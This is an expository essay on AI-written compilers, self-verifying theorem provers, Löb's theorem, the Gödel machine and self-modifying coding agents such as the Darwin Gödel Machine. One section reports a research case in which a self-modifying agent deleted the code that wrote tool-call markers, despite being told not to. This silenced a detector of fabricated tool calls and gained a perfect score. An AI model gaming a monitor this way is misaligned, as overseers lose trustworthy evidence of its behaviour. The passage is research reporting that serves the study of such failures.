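### Compilers and languages written by AI agents

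Language models can avoid most of this search because they have learned from code people have written. Since 2025, people have used them to write entire compilers and interpreters. A *compiler* serves the same purpose as an interpreter, but it first translates a program into another language, usually the processor's own instructions.

One early case began as a joke. In *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Willison describes how Geoffrey Huntley had Claude, Anthropic's language model, create a version of the programming language Go with its keywords replaced by Gen Z slang. A function definition begins with "slay". Huntley kept the model working on it for three months in 2025, and the result can run standard exercises such as binary search. He initially asked only for new keywords, which is a change of notation.

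In February 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The agents had no internet access. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he specified parts of its design and put most of his effort into the tests and the setup around the agents. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while building Linux, he had GCC, an existing compiler, build most of the files and Claude's compiler build the rest, so that each agent could look for errors in a different part. GCC also supplied the assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

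C is a familiar target. Lattner (2026) points out in *The Claude C Compiler* that compilers are a standard subject in computer science courses. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, describes Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, as generally impressed by the code.

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 built a small operating system with two programming languages, one of them run by an interpreter. This took 35 minutes. The agent then spent 6.2 hours writing the tools to build the system, including a C compiler, an assembler and a linker. GCC, an existing compiler, compiled the new C compiler once. The resulting program compiled its own source code to produce a second version, which compiled the same source to produce a third. The second and third versions were identical in every byte, so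 the output no longer depended on how GCC generates code.

Monperrus wrote no code. He gave the agent 28 prompts, half of them three words or fewer, such as "proceed". He also answered eight multiple-choice questions, choosing the agent's recommended option in seven. But he set the goals, including that the tools should compile themselves.

A compiler can reproduce itself exactly and still mistranslate something its own source code doesn't use. Of the 113 defects in the finished system's history, 45 produced no error message. In one case the compiler misread the code for a backspace as the letter b, so every b a user typed acted as a backspace and "build" came out as "uild". A test caught this by starting the whole system and comparing its output with the expected text.

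MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, tests whether a model can do what Piantadosi's learner does on a much larger scale. The model can run a program but can't see its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way, including on tests it hasn't seen. Epoch AI lists interpreters among the 25 target programs. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of the tasks in 14 hours for $251, and that METR and Epoch AI estimate a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. Another target is Pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code.

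Tests can only sample a program's behavior. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language that requires proofs instead. A person writes only a specification. For the maximum of a list, it would say that the result is in the list and that no member is larger. A language model then writes the program and proves three things: that some output meets the specification, that any two outputs that meet it are equal, and that the program's output meets it. Dafny, an existing verifier, checks the proofs. Because the specification allows only one output for each input, the model cannot change what the program computes, though it still affects how fast the program runs.

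The translator for Djinnlang is itself specified in Djinnlang. One model first wrote a temporary translator in Python, whose output the researchers checked by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then wrote the permanent translator from 4,088 lines of specification and proved all 2,106 required statements, at an estimated cost of $1,950. The new translator reproduced its own list of required statements byte for byte and checked its own proofs by running Dafny on them, so the researchers no longer needed the Python version. Because false statements can't be proved, attempting the proofs also exposed four mistakes in the human draft of the specification.

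Henniger and colleagues also specified an interpreter for a small programming language in 166 lines. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each wrote one and proved it correct. After a round of optimization, Claude's version ran 53 million steps a second and GPT-6 Astra's about 5 million. If a machine is to replace its own interpreter, such a proof is more reassuring than a set of passed tests, but it depends on the specification, which people checked, and on Dafny, which people supplied.

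Agents also build small languages to help with other tasks. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) includes tasks in Brainfuck, a language with only eight one-character commands that is very hard to write by hand. The agents used a familiar language, such as Python, to write a small assembler that generated the Brainfuck code. The assembler had names for memory cells and for operations like copying a value. Like Gauss's sign for congruence, it made programs much easier to write without adding anything Brainfuck couldn't already express.

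## Can a proof system replace its own checker and stay trustworthy?

The models that wrote verified interpreters did not change the verifier, Dafny. To change everything about its formal system, a machine would also have to change the program that determines what counts as a proof.

A practical reason to replace the checker is to shorten proofs. A small kernel accepts only small steps, so proofs become very long. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the theorem prover Milawa. Regrouping a statement with two "or"s takes eight steps under Milawa's original rules, but only one step in a checker with a regrouping rule.

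A single bad rule can make every sentence provable. Suppose someone adds a rule that allows A to be inferred from "A or B". An ordinary rule gives "0 = 1 or 0 = 0" from 0 = 0, and the new rule then gives 0 = 1. Every other sentence follows from 0 = 1.

*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) lists three ways to extend a prover. The first is to add the new rule directly to the basic ones, which invites mistakes. The second is to let users write programs of any complexity that carry out new rules by calling the basic ones. The third is to have the prover verify the code for a new rule and then add that code.

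Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s took the second approach. Its programs can create an object of the type "theorem" only by calling the basic rules, so a faulty program may fail but can't prove anything false. Lean's kernel provides a similar safeguard. But each use of a new rule has to go through all the small steps again. In *Metafunctions* (1979), Boyer and Moore objected that such a system "must plod through proofs at the lowest level". To avoid that, a machine has to prove once that a rule is safe for every input, and then use it without further justification.

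### FOL and metafunctions

Richard Weyhrauch's *Prolegomena* (1978) describes a working program, FOL, in which a theory and its metatheory interact. The theory's formulas are objects in the metatheory, which also has axioms for the theory's syntax and rules. Suppose the metatheory proves that whenever the theory proves "A or B", it also proves "B or A". A user who has proved "*p* or *q*" in the theory can then move to the metatheory, conclude that "*q* or *p*" is provable in the theory, and return with "*q* or *p*" as a theorem. The last step uses a *reflection rule*, which lets the user infer φ from a proof that φ is provable.

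Deriving everything in the upper theory is slow, so FOL also lets users attach a program to a symbol, which FOL runs instead of deriving the value. Boyer and Moore called this a "perilous act", fine for a careful implementor but not for careless users. If a user attached a multiplication program to the plus sign, FOL would conclude that 2 + 3 = 6.

Robert Boyer and J Moore wanted to make their prover faster without making it less trustworthy. It could derive the prime factorization theorem from basic axioms, but it had trouble canceling terms. It could reduce *x* + *y* = *x* + *z* to *y* = *z*, but only when the shared term came first on both sides, so it could not simplify (*a* + *i*) + (*b* + *k*) = *j* + (*k* + (*i* + *x*)) to *a* + *b* = *j* + *x*. No single lemma covers all such cases, because the shared terms can appear at any depth.

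They therefore wrote a function called CANCEL in the prover's own logic. It takes a description of an equation, lists the terms on each side, removes the shared ones and returns a description of the shorter equation. To state that a function *f* of this kind is correct, they used another function, MEANING, which takes the description of an expression and values for its variables, and returns the expression's value. Given the description of *x* + *y* and the values 5 and 6, it returns 11. The prover had to prove that, for every description *d* of an expression and all values *v*:

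MEANING(*f*(*d*), *v*) = MEANING(*d*, *v*), and *f*(*d*) also describes an expression.

After the prover had done this for CANCEL, it compiled the function and ran it directly on its own data, about as fast as code a programmer had written into the prover. Unlike Weyhrauch, Boyer and Moore did not have to describe the rules of inference inside the logic. MEANING also avoids the paradoxes of a language that defines its own truth, since it covers only expressions built from functions that already existed when Boyer and Moore introduced it.

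The first attempt at the proof exposed a bug in CANCEL, which removed every copy of a shared term even when one side had more copies than the other. It would have reduced *a* + *a* + *b* = *a* + *b* to 0 = 0 and accepted the equation as true, although *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives 2 = 1. One of the authors took less than a day to fix the function and guide the prover to a proof.

### Milawa's eleven checkers

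CANCEL added one procedure to a large prover. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) used the same general idea to replace the checker itself. Its system, Milawa, starts with a simple proof checker, Level 1, and replaces it ten times.

A proof in Milawa is a tree of steps. Each step has a conclusion, the name of a rule, and proofs of the rule's premises. The Level 1 checker tests each step against the basic rules of the logic. It takes up about 800 of the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp. The rest of the kernel carries out commands, such as proving a theorem or defining a function. One command, `switch`, installs a different checker.

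The new checker has to be a function that the user has defined in Milawa's logic. Before the kernel accepts the switch, the user must have proved the *fidelity claim*:

Whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there is a proof of the same conclusion that the Level 1 checker accepts.

The checker in use at the time has to accept the proof of this claim. The claim always compares the new level with Level 1, so Level 11 is compared with Level 1, not Level 10.

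Level 2 accepts, for example, the step from "A or B" to "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it can get there as follows:

1. "A or B" is given.
2. A basic rule allows "not-A or A" for any A.
3. Another basic rule, *cut*, leads from "A or B" and "not-A or C" to "B or C". With A in place of C, the result is "B or A".

Davis wrote a function that turns any Level 1 proof of "A or B" into a Level 1 proof of "B or A". He then proved that its output is always a well-formed proof, has the right conclusion and uses only valid steps. The Level 2 checker only checks that the two halves have changed places, and never runs the function. Moore stresses in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof, because Davis has proved that it exists.

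Davis could not jump from Level 1 to Level 11, because the proof would have been far too large. Even the fidelity claim for Level 2 took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes. He therefore chose each level's new rules so that they would shorten later proofs a good deal and the current checker could still manage the proof of fidelity. Davis and Myreen illustrate the effect with a theorem about how Milawa evaluates expressions, for which they tried to build a proof at every level:

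| Level | New kinds of step | Proof size (million Lisp pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules of the logic | Not completed | – |
| 2 | 26 rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from tracked assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core method for splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
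| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Main steps of a rewriting process | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

At Level 1, the attempt had used more than 25 gigabytes of memory when it failed. By Level 11, the checker is a theorem prover that can carry out a series of proof methods as one step.

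Davis planned the proofs in another prover, ACL2, and produced them with a user interface that lets people skip proofs and add any axiom. Neither program had to be reliable, because the kernel checked the finished proofs.

The kernel must also ensure that the program it installs matches the function in the fidelity claim. It creates both from one definition and prevents users from redefining its own functions. It also requires a proof that any recursive function, meaning one that calls itself, always finishes. Without this requirement, a user could define *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + 1 and derive the contradiction *f*(0) = *f*(0) + 1.

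If the fidelity claims are true, every switch is conservative, so Level 11 proves nothing that Level 1 could not prove with enough time and memory. Gödel's second theorem doesn't prevent the switches, because the fidelity claim is only that the new checker is no less trustworthy than the Level 1 rules, not that those rules are consistent.

But even a consistent system can prove a false fidelity claim. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, yet it proves that every sentence has a proof. If it had a `switch` command like Milawa's, it would approve a checker that accepts anything, and after the switch it would accept 0 = 1. Milawa's switches are safe only if what its logic proves about proofs is true, and Milawa can't establish that by checking more proofs.

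### Verifying Milawa from outside

Davis and Magnus Myreen established it with HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), in which variables can stand for functions and properties as well as individual objects. They proved three things:

- Milawa's rules of inference lead only to true statements.
- The kernel's code follows those rules, and `switch` installs a new checker only if everything it accepts is provable by them.
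- The software that runs the kernel executes it correctly.

The third result was the hardest, because an ordinary Lisp system has many megabytes of source code. Jitawa is a smaller Lisp system written for this purpose, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code for x86 processors. The three results combine into one theorem: for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems.

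A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem. Davis and Myreen ruled that out by running Milawa through all its switches on Jitawa, which took five days and produced no error. The verification revealed two minor bugs in the kernel, neither of which seemed to allow a false theorem. Many careful people had read this code, and both bugs appear in the text of Davis's dissertation.

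Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust HOL4, the processor model, a few hundred lines of unverified code, the operating system and the hardware. They also have to trust that the theorem's definitions express what its authors intended. The whole project took about four person-years.

HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because higher-order logic is stronger. Trusting that proof requires trusting HOL. John Harrison had already used HOL to prove that HOL without one of its axioms is consistent, and HOL with an extra axiom to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent. In both cases the stronger system proves the consistency of the weaker one, as we would expect from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

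Later projects have verified more of the software. Kumar (2016) presents a verified kernel for HOL, designed to run in a verified implementation of the programming language CakeML. Mario Carneiro's *Metamath Zero* presents a proof checker with a formal specification in its own language. Such a checker can verify that its own program follows its rules, though Gödel's second theorem still applies to those rules.

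### Löb's theorem

The fidelity claim implies that if the new checker accepts φ, then Level 1 proves φ. Sometimes a machine also needs to infer φ itself from the fact that Level 1 proves it.

Suppose a program that reasons in a system T is deciding whether to build a successor that also reasons in T. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. The first program can't check those proofs, because the successor hasn't found them yet. It could try to argue in general that the successor will act only on a proof in T, that what T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

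In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that blocks this argument. Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

One can derive this from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", but does not prove φ.
2. Let U be T with the added axiom "not φ". U is consistent, because a contradiction in U would amount to a proof of φ in T.
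3. U contains T, so U also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Since U has "not φ" as an axiom, it proves that T does not prove φ.
4. The argument in step 2 is simple enough to carry out inside U. So U proves that U is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system like U can't do this. T must therefore prove φ after all.

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. For the program, φ would be "this action of my successor is safe". The program can rely on a future proof of φ only if it can prove φ now, so it can't leave the decision to the successor. If T proved the implication for every φ, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so it would prove 0 = 1.

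FOL's reflection rule does not have this problem, because a user can apply it only after proving that φ is provable. If what T proves about provability is true, φ is already a theorem of T, so the rule adds no new theorems. The program, however, needs the implication from "φ is provable" to φ in advance, for proofs that nobody has found yet.

Milawa avoids the problem because it never has to justify its own policy for switching checkers. Davis decided that a proved fidelity claim is enough for a switch, and he and Myreen confirmed this in HOL4. A designer could build a more capable machine the same way, keeping the logic and the switching rule fixed and letting everything above them change. The machine could become much faster, but no switch would let it prove anything it couldn't already prove in principle.

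### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in a 2013 paper on what they called tiling agents. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* defines a tiling agent as one that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which creates another, and so on. The difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for such agents is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The obstacle also concerns the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is useful.

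A simple way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. If the parent reasons in T plus all the axioms "if T proves φ, then φ", it can trust a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can trust only a still weaker one, so each generation loses some strength. The parent could start at one of Turing's stages after all the finite ones, but because the stages are well-ordered, the series of trusted successors would still end.

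A better partial solution, which Benja Fallenstein devised, lets every generation use the same system. Take Peano arithmetic and add a symbol κ (kappa) for some unspecified whole number. Call the new system T_κ, and give it the following axiom for every statement φ(κ):

If κ is greater than 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

These axioms are safe whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially because κ is not greater than 0, so all theorems of T_κ are true. If κ is 1, each axiom states that a theorem of T_κ is true when κ is 0, which has just been shown, so all the theorems are again true. The same reasoning covers every later number.

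Suppose an agent acts only if T_κ proves that the action will keep things safe for the next κ steps. It considers taking one safe step and then handing over to a successor with the same policy. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only if T_κ proves that its action is safe for κ steps, and the axiom lets the agent conclude from such a proof that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the first step makes κ, so the agent can approve the successor. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. Because κ can be any number, there is no last step after which the guarantee ends.

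The argument works because T_κ does not prove that κ is greater than 0. If it did, it could prove its own consistency. The argument also requires that arithmetic be sound and that the goal be divisible into steps. The agents must prove with certainty that their actions are safe, which is rarely possible outside mathematics. Successors keep the same axioms, so the method doesn't explain how an agent could come to trust a system stronger than its own.

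In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked out a form of self-trust for an existing prover, HOL4. They wanted to derive "if HOL proves φ, then φ" for particular statements φ. By Löb's theorem, HOL can't do this without help unless it already proves φ, so they added a large cardinal assumption. The derivation has three parts:

1. The assumption provides enough sets to build a model of HOL inside HOL.
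2. HOL's rules are sound, so if HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model.
3. A program constructs a proof that φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it. So φ is true.

The third part is necessary because "φ is true in the model" is a statement about certain sets, while φ may be about numbers or computer programs. They had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to adapt Fallenstein's method with κ to HOL for systems that replace themselves. An agent that relied on this method could trust its successors' proofs only if it accepted that those cardinals exist, which HOL can't prove if it is consistent.

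## What happens when a program rewrites itself to do better?

Davis had to design Milawa's new checkers himself and decide which ones were worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that would do both itself. The *Gödel machine* may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help it reach its goal. It exists only as a design, but several recent working systems are named after it and use tests instead of proofs.

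### The Gödel machine

At the start, the machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. A *utility function* expresses the goal, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A rewrite then takes four steps:

1. **Axioms.** The initial software contains axioms that describe what each hardware instruction does, which events bring reward, what actions cost, what the designer knows about the environment, the initial contents of memory, and the utility function. It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. Memory includes the program itself, which isn't circular, since by Kleene's recursion theorem a program can obtain its own full text.
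2. **Search.** The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what some part of memory contains at a given time, so they can't insert a line that doesn't follow. In round *i*, the searcher runs every such program whose preset probability P is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for 2ⁱ·P steps. Shorter programs have higher probabilities, so they start earlier and run longer.
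3. **Target theorem.** These programs can also write a candidate rewrite. The searcher looks for a proof that, at some time *t* in the near future, *u*(run the rewrite) > *u*(keep searching), where *u* is the utility function.
4. **Switch.** If there is still enough time before *t*, the machine waits until then and hands control to the rewrite, which can overwrite all the software, including the searcher.

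The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment the change takes.

The target theorem guards against accepting a small improvement and missing a larger one, because it shows that switching now is better than continuing to search, even counting the chance of finding a better rewrite later. It also covers rewrites made after the switch, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new program will go on to do. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. For the rewrite to help in practice, the axioms also have to be true of the world. Axioms that wrongly state that a certain lever always gives a reward can still be consistent, and a machine that uses them may prove that it should keep pressing the lever indefinitely.

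### What the machine may change and what it must pass over

The machine can rewrite its own axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, it proves that it would work faster if it added some of its theorems to the axioms or replaced old axioms with them. Such a change is conservative, like Milawa's switches. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. It can even delete its proof searcher if the searcher only wastes time, as in a world where the best policy is to press a lever as fast as possible.

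Gödel's first theorem implies that a rewrite can help even when the axioms don't prove that it would. The Gödel machine has to ignore such rewrites, however much time it has. With limited time and memory, it also has to ignore rewrites whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people can't do much either when no such proof exists. But set theorists adopted large cardinal axioms without a proof, because of their consequences. The Gödel machine can act on uncertain evidence about its environment, since the target theorem compares *expected* rewards. Standard probability theory doesn't extend this to mathematics, because it gives every logical consequence of the axioms probability 1 and offers no way to weigh evidence for an axiom that nobody can prove.

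Suppose the machine considers adding the axiom that its own system is consistent. Before using the axiom in later decisions, it would have to prove that those decisions will be good, and Löb's theorem blocks the obvious argument. The machine has one way around this, because the target theorem is about reward rather than truth. If its axioms state that somebody pays for every theorem of ZFC it prints, it can prove in a much weaker system that a program listing those theorems will earn money, and then install the program without trusting ZFC.

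So a Gödel machine could add definitions, derived axioms and faster rules of inference, and it could change its standard of success if the change counted as an improvement under the old one. It could also run a stronger formal system if doing so increased its reward, but it couldn't adopt that system's additional axioms as a basis for its own proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program built around a language model can't prove that a rewrite of its own code will be an improvement. Even a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how the model was trained. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore keep a rewrite if it does well in tests.

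Their system, the DGM, starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that sends prompts to a language model and carries out the commands in the replies. The agent has two tools, a command line and a simple file editor. Each round goes as follows:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*). An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks, and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. Its first child halves its weight. Weak agents thus keep a small chance of becoming parents.
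2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The DGM tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and the best children on another 140. It discards any child that can no longer edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The changes the agents made to themselves included an editor that can replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and a procedure that attempts a task several times and has a model pick the best attempt.

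Self-modification contributed to the result. When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%. When each new agent had to build on the latest one, without an archive, the score reached 23.0%.

The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which the DGM had developed with o3-mini, scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the first agent. Some of the Polyglot changes probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have.

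### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM on a different problem. When its prompt got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call with made-up test results, without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

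One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing, and the imaginary tool calls continued. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the imaginary tool calls. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

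In the main experiments, o1 could see the private tests that decide whether an agent has solved a task. The researchers checked the logs and the modified code by hand and found no sign that agents had stored answers to particular tests.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented the deletion. If a Gödel machine had the detector's score as its utility function, and could prove that deleting the markers raises the score, it would delete them. Proof rules out rewrites that only appear to raise utility, but it doesn't help if the utility function measures the wrong thing.

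Testing also produces failed rewrites, which proof avoids. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. The DGM can tolerate so many failures because it runs agents in isolation and keeps the old versions. Schmidhuber designed his machine for a single run in which nothing can be repeated, so one bad rewrite could prevent any further ones.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

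The DGM treats a good score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026; first version October 2025) that this is often wrong. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, while those of a high scorer may not improve.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) rates an agent by the combined pass rate of the agent and all its descendants. If an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 7 of 10 each, its own score is 40% but its rating is 60%. The HGM picks parents at random, favoring those with high ratings. It creates and tests agents in separate steps, so an agent that keeps failing doesn't use up many tests. After *N* tests, it creates a new agent only if there are at most *N*^0.6 agents so far, which is about 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

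The HGM and the DGM started from the same agent and used the same language models. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM's score rose from 40.0% to 56.7%, and the DGM's rose to 53.3%. The gap is only two tasks, so it is weak evidence of which method finds better agents. The difference in computation is clearer, since the HGM used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

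Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can fit itself to a benchmark without getting better at programming in general. They therefore tested the best agent on 207 tasks that the HGM had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its first ancestor, so at least part of the gain was general. SWE-agent, which people designed, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model.

The name Gödel refers to a theorem in the paper. According to the theorem, someone who knew exactly how good an agent's best descendant would be on average could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, assuming that proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable, and only the final agent matters. The HGM has only an estimate from test results, so it doesn't have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

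### Rewriting the part that rewrites

In the DGM, people wrote the instructions that o1 follows when it suggests improvements, and the agents can't change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program in which one part does the tasks and another can modify the whole program, including its own code. The modifying part's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

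On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the DGM. It did better than the DGM outside programming. In one experiment, agents had to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, and the new system's accuracy on new papers rose from 0% to 71% in 100 rounds. The first agent scored 0% only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the 63% scored by an existing reviewing program is a better baseline. The original DGM stayed at 0%. A version that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the new system's score.

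The modifying part created a record of scores and a file of notes for its own use. In one note, it recorded that a recent change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and in the next it described a plan to correct this.

The researchers tested whether the modifying part had improved by moving it to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopping it from changing any further. In 50 rounds it produced agents that scored 0.62, while the original modifying part produced none that scored above 0 in the median run. This is good evidence that a program can improve the way it improves programs. But when both versions could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, they ended at 0.64 and 0.61, which is not a significant difference. The transferred version had a head start, but there is no clear sign that it could go further. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't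 shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

Systems also differ in when they change themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its tools while it is working on a task.

### Is self-reference the missing ingredient?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed an explanation for why self-improvement tends to stall. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. By analogy, they suggest that a system can keep improving itself only if it has a sufficiently complete description of itself and can use it to simulate its own operation. They call this ability *introspection*. They use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct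 programs with this ability, and prove that these programs are equivalent, in a certain sense, to Gödel machines.

One review of experiments concludes that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". They can monitor themselves to some extent, but no experiment shows that they have full access to their own workings. Part of the evidence is that models stop improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers. Without outside feedback, they often fail to correct errors in their reasoning and may make their answers worse. Systems like the DGM avoid this only by relying on external benchmarks.

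Another explanation fits this evidence at least as well: the models lack a reliable way to judge their changes. A complete self-description wouldn't provide one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* includes a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. The hyperagents also improved their modifying part without access to the language model's weights, the numbers set during training. The three researchers call the threshold a hypothesis. They have no single measure of complexity to locate it with, and they say that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't show that current models fall below it.

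### Did any of these programs change their formal system?

The three systems that ran changed the following parts of themselves:

| System | Prompts, tools and agent code | Instructions for modifying agents | Method of choosing parents | Model weights, Python, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Changed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| HGM | Changed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Changed | Changed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |

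They clearly made only the first of the five kinds of change. A new editing command works like a definition because it gives a short name to something the agent could already do from the command line.

The agents had no axioms to extend and translated nothing into another theory. The nearest thing to a new rule of inference was a check the DGM's best SWE-bench agent used to reject any of its own solutions that changed only the test files. This affected which solutions the agent submitted, but the benchmark still determined whether a problem was solved. Deleting the markers didn't change the standard of success either, because the detector still applied the same standard to a log that no longer contained the evidence.

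A successor called the Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closer to changing the standard for judging agents. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, it develops the evaluators along with the agents, in separate phases so that the goal doesn't shift too quickly. It therefore needs a way to tell a better evaluator from a more lenient one.

The collapse argument applies to these machines too. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the rewritten code, and even the Gödel machine's proof searcher, as data that one fixed process works on. If that process has access to the same language model and test results, it can reproduce every rewrite.

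A machine could try applying the DGM's method to axioms by adding one to a theorem prover and keeping it if the prover then does better. This would get around the Gödel machine's main restriction, because the machine wouldn't need a proof from its old axioms. But if the test counts how many statements the prover can prove, an axiom that makes the system inconsistent gets the highest score, since an inconsistent system proves every statement. The test would have to include false statements and penalize the prover for proving them. Even then, an axiom could pass every test and still imply a false statement that nobody had thought to include. The machine would also need someone to supply the correct answers, unless it could judge for itself which results are worth having.

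## How can a machine move a problem from one formalism to another?

Reformulating a problem sometimes helps more than adding an axiom. For example, suppose two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighboring squares. A program can place dominoes one at a time and back up when it gets stuck, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the board. Using the colors of the squares makes this search unnecessary. Diagonally opposite corners have the same color, so the board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so no covering exists.

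McCarthy (1964) posed this problem as a challenge for computers in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*. It is easy to state in first-order logic, but the counting argument doesn't readily translate into it, and he conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for programs.

He was right about one standard approach. Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe the usual encoding in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*. It has a true-or-false variable for each possible domino position and requires that exactly one of the positions covering each square be true. It doesn't mention colors. Most programs for such problems, called SAT solvers, rely on resolution, the rule Robinson introduced in 1965. Every resolution proof that no covering exists is exponentially long in the size of the board. In a 2018 competition with boards up to 20 × 20, no solver finished either of the two largest within 5,000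 seconds.

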